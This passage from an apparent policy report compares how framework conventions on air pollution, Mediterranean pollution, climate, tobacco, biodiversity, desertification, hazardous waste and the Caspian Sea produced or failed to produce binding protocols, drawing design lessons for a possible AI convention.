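| Volatile organic compounds (Geneva) | Year before adoption | −15% | −20% |

All three averages are statistically significant, but the sulphur result depends heavily on its starting year. The whole gap opened between 1980 and 1985, before governments adopted the Helsinki Protocol. When Isaksen measures from 1987, the year the protocol entered into force, the effect is small and no longer significant.

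Isaksen's explanation is that governments acted early because the 1979 convention was mainly about sulphur and they expected a protocol. If so, the convention achieved more than its weak wording suggests. But governments decided whether to join the Helsinki Protocol from 1985 onwards, when they already knew how their emissions had changed since 1980. Matching countries on their emissions before 1980 cannot correct for this. France, for instance, was replacing oil-fired power stations with nuclear ones at the time, for reasons largely unrelated to acid rain. Isaksen acknowledges that countries with falling emissions may simply have been more willing to ratify.

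The evidence is therefore stronger for nitrogen oxides than for sulphur. Two different methods give similar estimates for the first five years, and the count starts only a year before governments adopted the protocol. The freeze on nitrogen oxides changed more than the 30 per cent cut in sulphur. Road traffic was growing, so holding nitrogen oxide emissions steady could require real effort, while many governments were already on course to meet the sulphur target.

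Targets based on science did not necessarily require deeper cuts either. Finus and Tjøtta compared the Oslo Protocol's limits with a model of what each country would have done purely in its own interest, given what the others were doing. Isaksen reports that the two were very close. The Oslo method divided the cuts more sensibly and attracted countries that had stayed out in 1985, but it may have led them to do little more than they would have done anyway.

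### The Barcelona Convention and its compulsory first protocol

The air pollution convention was in force for more than four years before any of its protocols took effect. By 2018 Iceland and Turkey had been parties for 35 years without ratifying any of the protocols on sulphur, nitrogen oxides or volatile organic compounds.

Mediterranean governments had ruled out a purely general commitment of this kind. In February 1976 they adopted the Barcelona Convention against marine pollution together with two protocols. One restricts the dumping of waste from ships and aircraft, and the other deals with cooperation in emergencies such as oil spills. A state could become a party to the convention only if it joined at least one protocol at the same time. All three treaties entered into force in February 1978, so every party had some specific obligations from the first day. (The 1980 convention on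 certain conventional weapons has a similar rule.)

The rule still lets a state choose the protocol least demanding for it and refuse all the others. Had the air pollution convention included such a rule, a government could have satisfied it by joining the 1984 protocol on paying for monitoring, without cutting any pollution. The rule also requires at least one protocol to be ready when the convention opens for signature, and governments had none ready for the ozone convention in 1985.

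UNEP used the Mediterranean as the model for its regional seas programme, which began in 1974 and now covers 18 regions. Governments typically agree first on a non-binding action plan, then on a convention with protocols on particular kinds of pollution. Caribbean governments followed this pattern in 1983, when they adopted a convention and a protocol on oil spills on the same day, and they also copied the Barcelona rule.

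Some of the later Mediterranean protocols took much longer than others to enter into force. Governments adopted a protocol on land-based pollution in 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. They adopted one on offshore oil and gas drilling in October 1994, but it did not enter into force until March 2011, even though it needed only six ratifications.

The 1976 protocol on emergencies took effect within two years, and a centre in Malta still helps governments prepare for spills under its successor. Joining it required little of governments, and any coastal state might one day need its neighbours' help. Under the drilling protocol, governments had to do much more. They had to license offshore operations, make operators liable for damage and require them to carry insurance, which imposed costs on a valuable industry. States had another reason to ratify the emergency protocol, because doing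 so could gain them entry to the convention. By 1994 nearly all Mediterranean states were already parties, so the entry rule gave them no reason to ratify another protocol.

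## The climate convention: near-universal membership and slow obligations

Almost all governments joined the climate convention, which they could do without accepting any protocol. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change has 198 parties, according to Deccan Herald's *What is the UNFCCC and why is the US pulling out*. But its first numerical limits on emissions took effect in 2008, almost sixteen years after governments adopted the convention. The first limits under the ozone convention took effect a little over four years after its adoption.

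### Why negotiators followed the ozone model

The UN General Assembly chose the form of the treaty before talks began. Boisson de Chazournes explains in *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* that in December 1990 the Assembly asked a committee to negotiate "a framework convention, containing appropriate commitments", and any related treaties that states could agree on. This mandate allowed the committee to write a protocol at the same time, but it produced only the convention.

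The ozone treaties were the obvious model for the climate convention. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate change, cited the format of the Vienna Convention in its 1990 outline, *Possible Elements for Inclusion in a Framework Convention on Climate Change*. Robert Reinstein, a leading American negotiator, had worked on the Montreal Protocol, according to ADST's diplomatic oral history, *Negotiating the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2015). Bothe notes in *The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* that the European air pollution convention was a second precedent for proceeding in steps.

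Governments also disagreed too much for a detailed treaty. Most rich countries wanted to reduce emissions but had not agreed by how much, while the United States, the largest emitter of greenhouse gases, refused any duty to reduce them. Developing countries would not accept limits on their growth. Oil exporters feared for their revenue, and small island states feared rising seas. The text had to be ready for the Rio summit in June 1992, and more than 140 states finished it in under seventeen months. The Americans and Europeans had each proposed some control on CFCs in 1985, but in 1992 the United States would accept none on greenhouse gases, which made a quick protocol much less likely.

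### What the convention required

The convention's objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but the text does not specify that level (United Nations, 1992). All parties must publish inventories of their emissions and national programmes for dealing with climate change. The industrial countries listed in Annex I must also adopt policies to limit their emissions. The richer ones, listed in Annex II, must help developing countries pay for reporting and for agreed climate measures.

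The convention's drafters put the date and the level of its emissions target in separate clauses. One recognises that a return to "earlier levels" by 2000 would help. The other requires governments to report on policies aimed at returning to 1990 levels, but gives no date. So although the convention is often said to have set a target of returning to 1990 emissions by 2000, a government that missed that target broke no clear duty.

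The most useful clause was probably the one requiring the first conference of the parties to review whether the industrial countries' commitments were adequate. According to Boisson de Chazournes, governments already knew in 1992 that these commitments were inadequate. The convention entered into force in March 1994, and a year later in Berlin the parties found the commitments inadequate and opened talks on binding limits. They adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, so the framework had worked fairly quickly up to that point.

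### From Kyoto to Paris

| Treaty | Adopted | In force | Who was bound to what | Global fossil CO₂ in the year of entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | May 1992 | March 1994 | All parties to report and plan, Annex I countries to adopt policies that limit emissions | About 23 billion tonnes |
| Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | February 2005 | Most Annex I countries to meet numerical limits for 2008–2012 | About 30 billion tonnes |
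| Paris Agreement | December 2015 | November 2016 | All parties to submit national pledges and report on them, with no duty to achieve the pledged amounts | About 35 billion tonnes |

Kyoto capped each industrial country's total emissions and let governments choose how to stay below the cap, including by buying allowances from one another. But negotiators had left many of the rules on counting and trading for later, and governments were reluctant to ratify until they knew what those rules would be. The parties settled them only in 2001, in 39 decisions.

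By then the United States had refused to ratify. The protocol could enter into force only if the industrial countries that ratified it accounted for at least 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Without the United States, that threshold could not be met unless Russia ratified, which gave Russia more bargaining power, as Bothe observed in 2003. Russia ratified in 2004.

*Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* (Stoddard, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that countries complied fully with Kyoto's emission limits, though Canada had withdrawn before the first commitment period ended. Some limits were easy to meet. Russia only had to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level, and they had already fallen far below it when its economy collapsed. In 2012 the parties adopted a second round of limits for the years to 2020, but it entered into force only on the last day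 of 2020.

The Paris Agreement is a protocol in the sense used here, though it isn't called one. It entered into force in less than a year, while Kyoto took more than seven. Much of the difference is probably because Paris required less, since a government could ratify it without accepting any cut it had not chosen. Stoddard and colleagues call this a clear weakening for developed countries. But Paris also extended pledges to countries that had no limits under Kyoto.

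Before the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time, 194 of 197 nations had ratified it (Climate Home News, *Which countries have not ratified the Paris climate agreement?*, 2018). The withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. A month later, the American government also gave notice that it would leave the convention itself on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). It was officially absent from the climate conference in Turkey that November, where visiting American politicians promised that the country would rejoin the Paris Agreement (Volcovici, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, 2026).

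The United States was the first industrial country to ratify the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. It then remained a party for more than three decades while refusing to ratify the Kyoto Protocol and leaving the Paris Agreement twice. Near-universal membership is therefore weak evidence that the convention constrained the countries that mattered most.

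### Lists of countries with no way off

The climate convention assigned its heavier duties to countries listed by name. Annex I originally listed 35 states and the European Economic Community, mostly OECD members and former communist countries. The Montreal Protocol had instead used a consumption threshold and a ten-year delay for developing countries. The climate convention's lists had no threshold or end date.

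Kyoto's negotiators kept the division between Annex I countries and the rest. Their mandate covered new commitments only for Annex I countries, so China and other fast-growing economies received no limits. In 2003 Bothe described the United States as by far the largest emitter, but it is now second to China. South Korea joined the OECD in 1996 but was never added to Annex I.

Critics argue that the lists allowed emerging economies to put off commitments as their emissions rose. Stoddard and colleagues reply that the convention contained clear procedures for changing the lists, so the inflexibility was political rather than a fault of design. The convention's text supports them only in part. The parties had to review the lists by the end of 1998, but they could reclassify a country only "with the approval of the Party concerned". A developing country could also volunteer for the industrial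 countries' duties. Neither procedure could reclassify a country that preferred to keep its existing, cheaper obligations.

Some division of duties between developed and developing countries was fair, and developing countries were unlikely to join without one. Between 1990 and 2018, their emissions per person averaged less than a quarter of those in developed countries. But the drafters made a mistake in not including a rule for when a country's duties should change.

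### The missing voting rule

Under the convention, three quarters of the parties voting can adopt an amendment if consensus fails, but there is no such rule for protocols. The drafters left the voting rule for protocols to the rules of procedure, which the first conference had to adopt by consensus. The draft rules would have allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort.

*The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) describes how oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected to the draft rule on voting, on the advice of American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel companies. The lobbyists openly passed notes to delegates during meetings. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the oil exporters insisted at Berlin that all protocols should need consensus. Donor and developing countries also disagreed about financial decisions, which donors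 wanted made by consensus and developing countries wanted put to a vote. The parties have applied all the draft rules except the one on voting ever since, so consensus remains the default for everything the convention doesn't cover.

Later attempts at compromise failed. A paper that the convention's secretariat, the UNFCCC, prepared for the Kyoto conference suggested a seven-eighths majority. With all 171 parties voting, a proposal would have needed 150 votes, so 22 countries could have blocked it. OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, had 11 members at the time, too few to block a proposal alone. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed amending the convention to add a voting rule, because an amendment needed only three quarters of the votes. They never gathered enough support, and the amendment would have bound only the states that ratified it.

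The parties have never defined consensus, so the chair has considerable discretion to decide whether it exists. Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, launched the Kyoto talks in Berlin over the objections of OPEC members, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Challenges Consensus Rule at Heart of UN Climate Talks* (2013). Later chairs overruled Bolivia in 2010 and ignored Russia's request to speak in 2012. At Copenhagen in 2009, however, six countries prevented the formal adoption of an accord that most governments supported.

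Depledge concludes that the lack of a voting rule did not prevent Kyoto or Paris, but that it let small groups of objectors cause the parties to weaken, postpone or abandon countless decisions. A voting rule might have reduced this obstruction even if nobody had used it, as the Montreal Protocol's rule may have done. It would not have solved Kyoto's main problem, the United States' failure to ratify, because a majority that adopted a stronger protocol still could not have made the United States ratify it.

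### Whether the framework delayed action

Global carbon dioxide emissions in 2018 were about 60 per cent higher than in 1990. Between 1990 and 2019 people released more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels (872 billion tonnes) than in the previous 240 years (804 billion), according to Stoddard and colleagues. LibreTexts' *A Brief History of Climate Diplomacy* describes the convention as having "little real content" and argues that diplomats became good at writing agreements with little effect on emissions.

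The more serious criticism is that the framework made matters worse by letting governments cite one treaty, and then talks on the next, as proof that they were acting. The history of Kyoto partly supports this, since governments waited for a protocol, then for its detailed rules, and then for Russia to ratify it.

Stoddard and colleagues supply much of the evidence for this charge and write scathingly of "carefully crafted political statements" that barely affected emissions. But while they find that criticisms of the treaty's design have "some explanatory value", they put more weight on deliberate obstruction, unequal power and the failure of rich countries to lead. They single out the United States and the fossil fuel industry. If they are right, a treaty with a different design would have faced the same opposition.

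In the convention's defence, no stronger text that included the United States was available in 1992. Bothe thinks the soft obligations probably explain why states ratified so smoothly. The convention also gave governments a common reporting system and a yearly meeting where they could respond to new science. Boisson de Chazournes thinks the IPCC's 1995 report contributed a good deal to Kyoto. Even Stoddard and colleagues accept that Kyoto's entry into force and the adoption of the Paris Agreement each prompted more national climate laws.

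This defence is weaker against the idea of a treaty with fewer members. Most rich countries other than the United States wanted emissions cuts in 1992, and after 2001 they went ahead with Kyoto without it. They might have done the same a decade earlier, although they had not agreed on the size of the cuts, and their industries would have faced American competitors with no limits on emissions.

Government papers from 1991 and 1992 would be better evidence of whether the framework delayed binding limits than global emissions are, because nobody knows how emissions would have changed under a different treaty or none. The charge of delay becomes much stronger if European governments were ready to sign binding limits among themselves and dropped the idea because a framework was on offer. If they doubted that their own parliaments would approve such limits, the framework probably caused little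 delay.

National records could also show whether ministers postponed carbon taxes or other measures because they expected international rules. With acid rain, by contrast, governments may have cut sulphur early because they expected a protocol. Researchers could also use Isaksen's method to estimate Kyoto's effect on the countries it bound. A large effect would suggest that binding limits worked and that waiting until 2008 for them led to higher emissions, but it would not show that governments could have agreed on them sooner.

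## Tobacco control: a framework that carried most of the rules itself

Health officials who planned a tobacco treaty in the 1990s expected to leave rules on advertising, smuggling and other subjects to protocols, as the climate convention left its numerical limits to a protocol. Governments instead put most of the rules, some with deadlines of three or five years, into the convention they adopted in 2003, and they have added only one protocol since.

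### The plan for a family of protocols

When the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) chose a framework convention in 1996, the WHO had never used its power to adopt treaties. It has since used that power again, for a pandemic agreement. Burci (2020), in *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, describes the choice of a framework convention as a compromise. Officials wanted a binding treaty, but they expected states with large tobacco interests to refuse strict obligations at the start.

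In *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2000), Taylor and Bettcher argued for this approach by pointing to the treaties on ozone and European air pollution, whose parties could add protocols as the science improved or political agreement grew. Tobacco control had little need to wait for better science. As Taylor and Bettcher acknowledged, the evidence of harm was much firmer than for many environmental problems. Rich countries had also been trying out control measures since the 1960s, so health officials already knew most of the rules they wanted.

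In March 2000, representatives of 142 states discussed a draft, which WHO (2000) published with their comments. The draft would have required the parties to prepare protocols on advertising, smuggling and the treatment of tobacco dependence, and possibly one on packaging. It also contained specific rules, such as a tax of at least two thirds of the price of a pack. Some delegations wanted to move the detail into protocols, while others wanted more of it in the convention. Officials at first hoped to negotiate several protocols alongside the convention, a hope Burci attributes to inexperience. WHO's member states told the negotiators to concentrate on the convention.

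In March 2003, *World Health Organization's Framework Convention for Tobacco Control* (Fidler, 2003) still described protocols on advertising, product regulation, illicit trade and liability as the intended next step. The table compares these plans with the results.

| Subject | Planned form | In the 2003 convention | Added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Protocol | Ban within five years, with an exception for constitutional limits | Guidelines |
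| Packaging | Protocol or annex | Health warnings and a ban on misleading labels within three years | Guidelines |
| Treatment of dependence | Protocol | Duty to promote quitting and treatment | Guidelines |
| Contents of products | Protocol | General duty to regulate | Partial guidelines |
| Smuggling | Protocol | Duty to prohibit it and to mark packs | Protocol |
| Liability | Protocol | Duty to consider legal action and to cooperate | Neither |

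Negotiations over the detailed text nearly failed. Negotiators held six sessions between October 2000 and February 2003, and after the first four they had agreed on almost nothing. Burci blames this partly on health officials who were new to treaty talks and refused to weaken their proposals, which gave other delegations an excuse to propose weak alternatives. The chair rescued the talks in 2002 with his own text. States adopted the convention by consensus in May 2003, and it entered into force in February 2005.

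### A firm duty beside a soft one

Burci calls the result a "mixed instrument", or hybrid convention. Article 11, on packaging, is one of its firm provisions. Within three years of becoming bound, a party must ban misleading labels. It must also require health warnings that cover at least 30 per cent of the main surfaces of a pack, and preferably half, which an inspector could check by measuring.

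Article 6, on tax, is much weaker. In it, governments recognise that higher prices reduce smoking, but Fidler finds no substantive duty to raise them, only a duty to report tax rates and trends in consumption. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026) says governments must at least consider tax as part of their health policy. Even on that stronger reading, the article sets no rate or deadline, and it omits the two-thirds minimum that was in the 2000 draft.

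Article 13 requires a comprehensive ban on tobacco advertising within five years, but a state whose constitution protects commercial speech need only restrict advertising as far as its constitution allows. Health officials had wanted a total ban in every country. In return for concessions like this one, the negotiators prohibited reservations, although the United States argued that it could hardly win approval at home without them.

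Most of these rules concern what a government does inside its own borders, so it is less obvious why states needed a treaty. According to Burci, internationally agreed standards are harder for tobacco companies to attack, and health ministers can cite them when asking their own governments for money and support. The domestic focus probably also made detailed rules easier to accept. A country that bans cigarette advertising can expect less smoking at home even if its neighbours do nothing, whereas a country that acts alone to cut carbon emissions gains little.

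### One protocol and eight guidelines

At their second conference, in July 2007, the parties started talks on a smuggling protocol and unanimously adopted guidelines on smoke-free places, according to WHO's *New guidelines adopted on smoke-free environments*. Governments could use the guidelines at once, but the protocol did not take effect until September 2018.

The protocol on smuggling took almost four years to negotiate, although smuggling had looked like the easiest subject for one. Around 2000, smugglers were moving an estimated 355 billion cigarettes a year, about a third of all cigarette exports, and governments were losing the tax on them. The talks were slow partly because it was hard to design a system for tracking cigarettes that didn't depend on the tobacco companies. The parties adopted the protocol in November 2012. It requires them to license the supply chain, trace packs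 through it, create criminal offences and help one another with prosecutions and extradition.

The protocol needed 40 parties to enter into force, according to the cancer organisation UICC. The convention also needed 40 and entered into force in 21 months, while the protocol took almost six years. By March 2026, the convention had 183 parties and the protocol had 72.

The parties have dealt with most of the other subjects through guidelines, and there are now eight sets. Officials and technical experts draft them, and the conference of the parties adopts them by consensus, without ratification. In the guidelines on smoke-free places, for example, the parties agreed that ventilation and separate smoking areas do not protect people effectively. In those on packaging, they recommended that governments consider plain packs without brand designs. In 2024 a committee of the conference proposed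 new guidelines on cross-border advertising, according to the WHO FCTC Conference of the Parties' *Fifth report of Committee B* (2024).

Guidelines are not binding, but Burci argues that they may count as "subsequent agreements between the parties", which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lists among the means of interpreting a treaty. If so, a guideline can settle what an existing duty means. For example, a government that allowed smoking rooms in offices would struggle to argue that it had met its duty to protect workers from smoke. But a guideline cannot create a duty that the convention lacks. The guidelines on tax, for example, recommend regular increases to keep pace with inflation and incomes, but a government that ignores them does not breach the convention.

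The convention has also helped governments defend their tobacco rules against legal challenges. Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's packaging rules under an investment treaty and lost in 2016, and Australia's plain packaging law survived a challenge at the World Trade Organization in 2018. According to Burci, tribunals in almost all such cases treated the convention as evidence of a worldwide consensus that these measures are legitimate.

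Guidelines can also stall. The guidelines on the contents of tobacco products are still only partial, and at their eighth conference the parties suspended the mandate of the group drafting them, according to a later paper for the WHO FCTC Conference of the Parties.

Guidelines could not have handled illicit trade, the one subject that got a protocol. Governments need binding commitments from one another before they extradite suspects or rely on a shared tracing system, whereas a health ministry can follow a guideline on warning labels by itself.

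### Whether smoking fell faster

Between 1990 and 2019, the share of people over 15 who smoked fell from 27.8 to 19.6 per cent, but population growth raised the number of smokers from 0.99 to 1.14 billion, according to figures in *A cross-national analysis of demographic variation in daily smoking across 22 countries*. The decline began well before the convention, so to show that the convention helped, researchers need evidence that it led governments to adopt stronger measures and that those measures reduced smoking.

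The evidence on the measures themselves is good. *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention* (Gravely, Giovino and colleagues, 2017) covered 126 countries and five measures: taxes, smoke-free laws, warnings, advertising bans and help with quitting. It compared the number of measures each country had raised to the highest standard between 2007 and 2014 with the change in smoking between 2005 and 2015. Each additional measure was associated with a fall of 1.57 percentage points in the share of people who smoke, or 0.94 points after adjustment for region, income and membership of the convention. *The effects of tobacco control policies on global smoking prevalence* (Flor, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) estimated that there would have been about 100 million fewer smokers if 155 countries had adopted strict rules and high prices in 2009.

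Gravely and colleagues found an association, and governments may find it easier to pass strong laws where the public is already turning against smoking. The result also provides little evidence about the treaty's effect, because strong measures were associated with less smoking in non-member countries too. Membership by itself made no significant difference, but this was a weak test because the sample included only ten non-members.

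Hiilamo and Glantz (2021), in *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures*, examined whether the treaty led countries to adopt the measures. Countries that had ratified earlier were more likely to have smoking bans and pictorial warnings by 2018 or 2019, even after adjustment for their earlier policies, income and administrative capacity. But the governments keenest on tobacco control may simply have ratified first. Tax was the exception, in that a country's earlier policy did predict its later one, as one would expect if the soft article on tax had changed little.

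Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, skipped the intermediate step and tested whether cigarette consumption fell faster after 2003. They used figures for 71 countries that smoke over 95 per cent of the world's cigarettes. In simplified form, their first test was:

Δyₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − 2003)Dₜ + error

Here Δyₜ is the change in cigarettes smoked per adult from one year to the next, and Dₜ is 0 up to 2003 and 1 afterwards. A negative c would mean that the decline sped up at once, and a negative d would mean that it kept speeding up. The estimates were +24 for c and +1.7 for d. Neither was statistically significant, and both pointed, if anything, towards a slower decline. Moving the cutoff to 1999, when talks began, or to the year the treaty became binding on each country made no important difference.

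For the second test, Hoffman and colleagues predicted each country's consumption from its economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development. By 2008 adults worldwide were smoking an average of 150 more cigarettes than predicted, but only a gap above 364 would have been statistically significant. A margin that wide could also have hidden a moderate benefit. By 2013 adults in rich countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, and those in poorer countries over 500 more. They suggest that companies may have moved their marketing to countries with weaker rules, although rising incomes could also explain the increase.

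Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024) used a similar method in their reply, *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, and reached the opposite conclusion.

| | Hoffman and colleagues | Paraje and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Cigarettes per adult | Smokers under 25, and quitting at ages 45–59 |
| Countries | 71, including China | 170, without China |
| Period | 1970–2015 | Ten years either side of each country's ratification |
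| World result | No significant acceleration | 24 million fewer young smokers, 2 million more quitters |
| Rich countries | Less smoking than predicted | Slower decline in youth smoking |
| Poorer countries | More smoking than predicted | Faster decline in youth smoking |

Paraje and colleagues reasonably argue that young people respond most to new rules, and that trends from the 1970s are a poor guide to what would have happened after 2003. But their estimate of 24 million has a 95 per cent interval from 0.4 to 47.6 million, and it depends on extending a curved trend ten years into the future. They also leave out China, which has about a third of the world's smokers and where youth smoking rose after ratification. Their data come from a model that fills gaps between surveys and smooths the results. Hoffman and colleagues had rejected such data because smoothing can hide or blur the sudden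 changes these tests are meant to detect. Paraje and colleagues found similar results in the 65 countries with the most surveys, which partly answers this objection.

The two studies measure different outcomes, so both could be correct. Neither has a comparison group like the one Isaksen used for air pollution, because almost every country joined the convention. It therefore probably spread effective measures, but whether it made smoking fall faster worldwide is still uncertain.

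### What the hybrid form gained and lost

The first parties had to meet the packaging rules by February 2008, less than five years after states adopted the convention. The first ozone limits came about as quickly, but they required a second treaty. The tobacco rules also applied to every party. If governments had left packaging and advertising to protocols, many would probably have stayed out, as most have with the protocol on smuggling.

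Precise duties did not guarantee compliance. By 2014 only 16 of the 126 countries that Gravely and colleagues studied had a complete advertising ban, although the five-year deadline had passed for most of them. The convention's exception for countries whose constitutions prevent a complete ban explains some of the shortfall. The convention also has few means of enforcement, and by 2020 no party had accepted its optional procedure for compulsory arbitration.

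Tobacco also suited a hybrid treaty unusually well, because its dangers were well understood and negotiators could copy rules that countries had already tested. Drafters of AI rules would largely lack these advantages.

The 2003 text is weakest on tax, which researchers widely regard as the most effective measure. Paraje and colleagues found that after ten years, youth smoking was 22 per cent below its earlier trend in the 23 countries that raised cigarette taxes substantially around the time they ratified, and 7 per cent below in the others. If consensus fails, the convention allows three quarters of the parties voting to adopt a protocol, so a few objectors could not block one on tax as they could under the climate convention. Even so, the parties have left tax to guidelines.

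## Frameworks that stalled or stayed empty

Tobacco negotiators put most of their rules in the convention, so they depended little on protocols. Governments dealing with biodiversity, desertification and the Caspian Sea left much more for later. They then took many years to agree on protocols, never agreed on any, or finished protocols that hardly any of them ratified.

### A test for emptiness

A convention's general duties may still become specific as long as it is in force, so a test for an empty framework needs a time limit. Ten years from adoption is reasonable. A convention fails the test if, by then, no specific duty is in force or the states that matter most to the problem have not accepted the duties that exist. A specific duty is one that deals with the problem itself and that an outsider could check. Duties to report, do research or draw up plans don't count, because almost every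 framework has them.

The ozone convention passes easily, and the European air pollution convention passes with about two years to spare. The climate convention fails because the Kyoto Protocol took effect almost thirteen years after governments adopted the convention. But Kyoto eventually bound most industrial countries, so the convention stalled rather than stayed empty.

The ten-year cutoff is arbitrary and far too long for a fast-moving technology. The test also covers only what states have formally accepted. A convention could fail it and still have changed what governments do, but showing that would require separate evidence.

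### Biodiversity, desertification and the Caspian Sea

Governments adopted the Convention on Biological Diversity in May 1992. Its first protocol, the Cartagena Protocol, entered into force in 2003, and its second, the Nagoya Protocol, in 2014. Villalobos and Maas count gaps of ten and twenty-one years from the convention's entry into force. Under the Cartagena Protocol, an exporter needs the importing country's consent before first shipping genetically modified seeds for planting. The Nagoya Protocol covers sharing the benefits of genetic resources, such as plants used to develop medicines.

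The convention therefore missed the ten-year limit by a little over a year, and it also does badly on the second part of the test. Argentina, Australia, Canada and the United States grow a large share of the world's genetically modified crops, and none of them has joined the Cartagena Protocol. The convention has two working protocols but is still fairly empty on its main subject. Neither protocol deals with the main cause of species loss on land, the clearing of habitat for farming, and the parties have set only non-binding targets for it. They fully met none of their twenty targets for 2020, and in 2022 they adopted new ones for 2030.

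The desertification convention of 1994 is a clearer case. It has almost universal membership, and it requires affected countries to give "due priority" to the problem and to prepare national action programmes. It has regional annexes but no article on protocols, and the parties had adopted no protocols by the end of 2024. At a conference in Riyadh that December, African governments asked for a binding protocol on drought. Richer countries preferred something weaker, and the parties put off the decision. Membership requires so little of governments that Canada could leave and return casually. It gave notice in 2013 that it was leaving the convention, which it called too bureaucratic, and rejoined a few years later.

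The Tehran Convention, a framework convention on the Caspian Sea's marine environment, has stalled repeatedly but has still produced protocols. The five states around the sea, Azerbaijan, Iran, Kazakhstan, Russia and Turkmenistan, signed it in November 2003. It entered into force in August 2006, according to ECOLEX's *Framework Convention for the Protection of the Marine Environment*. The first protocol, on oil spills, took effect almost ten years after that. A third protocol entered into force in November 2025, as announced in the Tehran Convention's *Protocol on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2025).

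### Two liability protocols that hardly anyone ratified

The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, a hybrid, is not empty either. Its parties promised a protocol on liability "as soon as practicable" and adopted one in December 1999, after six years of negotiation. The protocol makes exporters liable for damage until the disposal company takes over the waste, and requires them to carry insurance.

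The UN Treaty Collection's *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage* lists 12 of the 20 ratifications the protocol needs to enter into force. Thirteen states signed it, ten of them European, including France and the United Kingdom. Colombia is the only signatory that ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database's page of the same title shows no new party since April 2019. Seven of the twelve parties are African states, which are more likely to receive hazardous waste than to export it. Eight more ratifications from similar countries would bring the protocol into force but still bind few of the exporters it was written for.

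The second protocol followed an accident in January 2000, when a dam at a gold mine in Baia Mare, Romania, burst and released cyanide into rivers that flow into Hungary. Governments adopted the protocol in Kiev in May 2003, under two European conventions from 1992, one on shared rivers and lakes and one on industrial accidents. It would make companies liable for damage that such accidents cause across borders. Twenty-two states signed on the first day and two more later that year. The protocol needs sixteen ratifications to enter into force, and the UN Treaty Collection's *Protocol on Civil Liability and Compensation for Damage* lists one, by Hungary in June 2004. Romania signed but has not ratified.

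### Where the years went

The table separates the two stages, agreeing on a protocol and ratifying it, in rounded years.

| Protocol | From convention to adoption of the protocol | From adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified organisms (Cartagena, 2000) | 8 | 4 |
| Genetic resources (Nagoya, 2010) | 18 | 4 |
| Liability for hazardous waste (Basel, 1999) | 11 | Not in force after almost 27 |
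| Liability for industrial accidents (Kiev, 2003) | 11 | Not in force after 23 |
| Caspian oil spills (2011) | 8 | 5 |
| Caspian pollution from land (2012) | 9 | 11 |
| Caspian wildlife (2014) | 11 | Not in force after 12 |
| Caspian impact assessment (2018) | 15 | 7 |

**No timetable.** Each of these protocols took at least seven years to agree, and none of the parent conventions set a date for one. The biodiversity convention only asked its parties to consider whether they needed a protocol on modified organisms. The ozone negotiators, by contrast, asked in 1985 for a protocol by 1987, if possible, and they got one. Villalobos and Maas suggest that an AI convention could list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. This would probably shorten the first stage, though states could still fail to agree by the deadline. It would not help with the second stage, after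 a protocol is agreed. The Basel parties had a clear duty to produce a liability protocol and did so, but it then stalled.

A timetable also needs a body that meets often enough to keep to it. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Пять стран согласовали программу по защите Каспийского моря* (2026) reports that the Caspian states held their fifth regular conference in May 2014 and only their seventh in September 2026, when they agreed a work programme for 2026 and 2027. Twenty years after the convention entered into force, the UN Environment Programme was still providing its interim secretariat, according to Euronews (2026). The five states are still negotiating a fifth protocol, on monitoring and the exchange of information. President Putin backed it in October 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия поддержала разработку протокола по мониторингу Каспия* (2026). By contrast, shared monitoring of European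 air pollution came first and made the later protocols possible.

**Opponents inside the talks.** A broad framework includes reluctant states in the negotiations, where the consensus rule lets them delay a protocol. In February 1999 the Miami Group, six exporters of farm goods, blocked the protocol on genetically modified organisms at Cartagena. One of them was the United States, which had never ratified the biodiversity convention and attended only as an observer. Governments reached agreement a year later, with looser rules for grain meant for food or animal feed than for seeds. Most of the Miami Group then stayed out of the protocol they had helped to weaken. The consensus rule also hindered the talks on autonomous weapons.

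A majority vote would have dealt with only part of this. Outvoted exporters could still have refused to ratify, and the protocol would have had stricter rules and much the same members. That might have been better for importing countries, because the rules also apply to shipments they receive from non-parties.

Each protocol to the Tehran Convention needs a second round of ratification, by all five Caspian states, before it takes effect. For each protocol now in force, a different state ratified last, according to the convention secretariat's list of dates. Four states had ratified the oil spill protocol by the end of 2012, but Kazakhstan did not ratify it until March 2016. Russia was last to ratify the protocol on pollution from land, almost two years after the fourth state. Iran was last on impact assessment, nearly four years after the fourth. Azerbaijan and Russia have still not ratified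 the protocol on wildlife. The pattern looks more like ordinary delay in five capitals than opposition from one state, and delay in any one of them can hold up a protocol.

The same rule can also delay separate treaties. In August 2018 the five states signed a standalone convention on the Caspian's legal status. Eight years later it was still not in force because Iran had not ratified it, according to Vesti.az's *Восемь лет спустя*. Under a framework, though, each protocol needs its own ratification, so a slow or unwilling parliament has several chances to delay the process.

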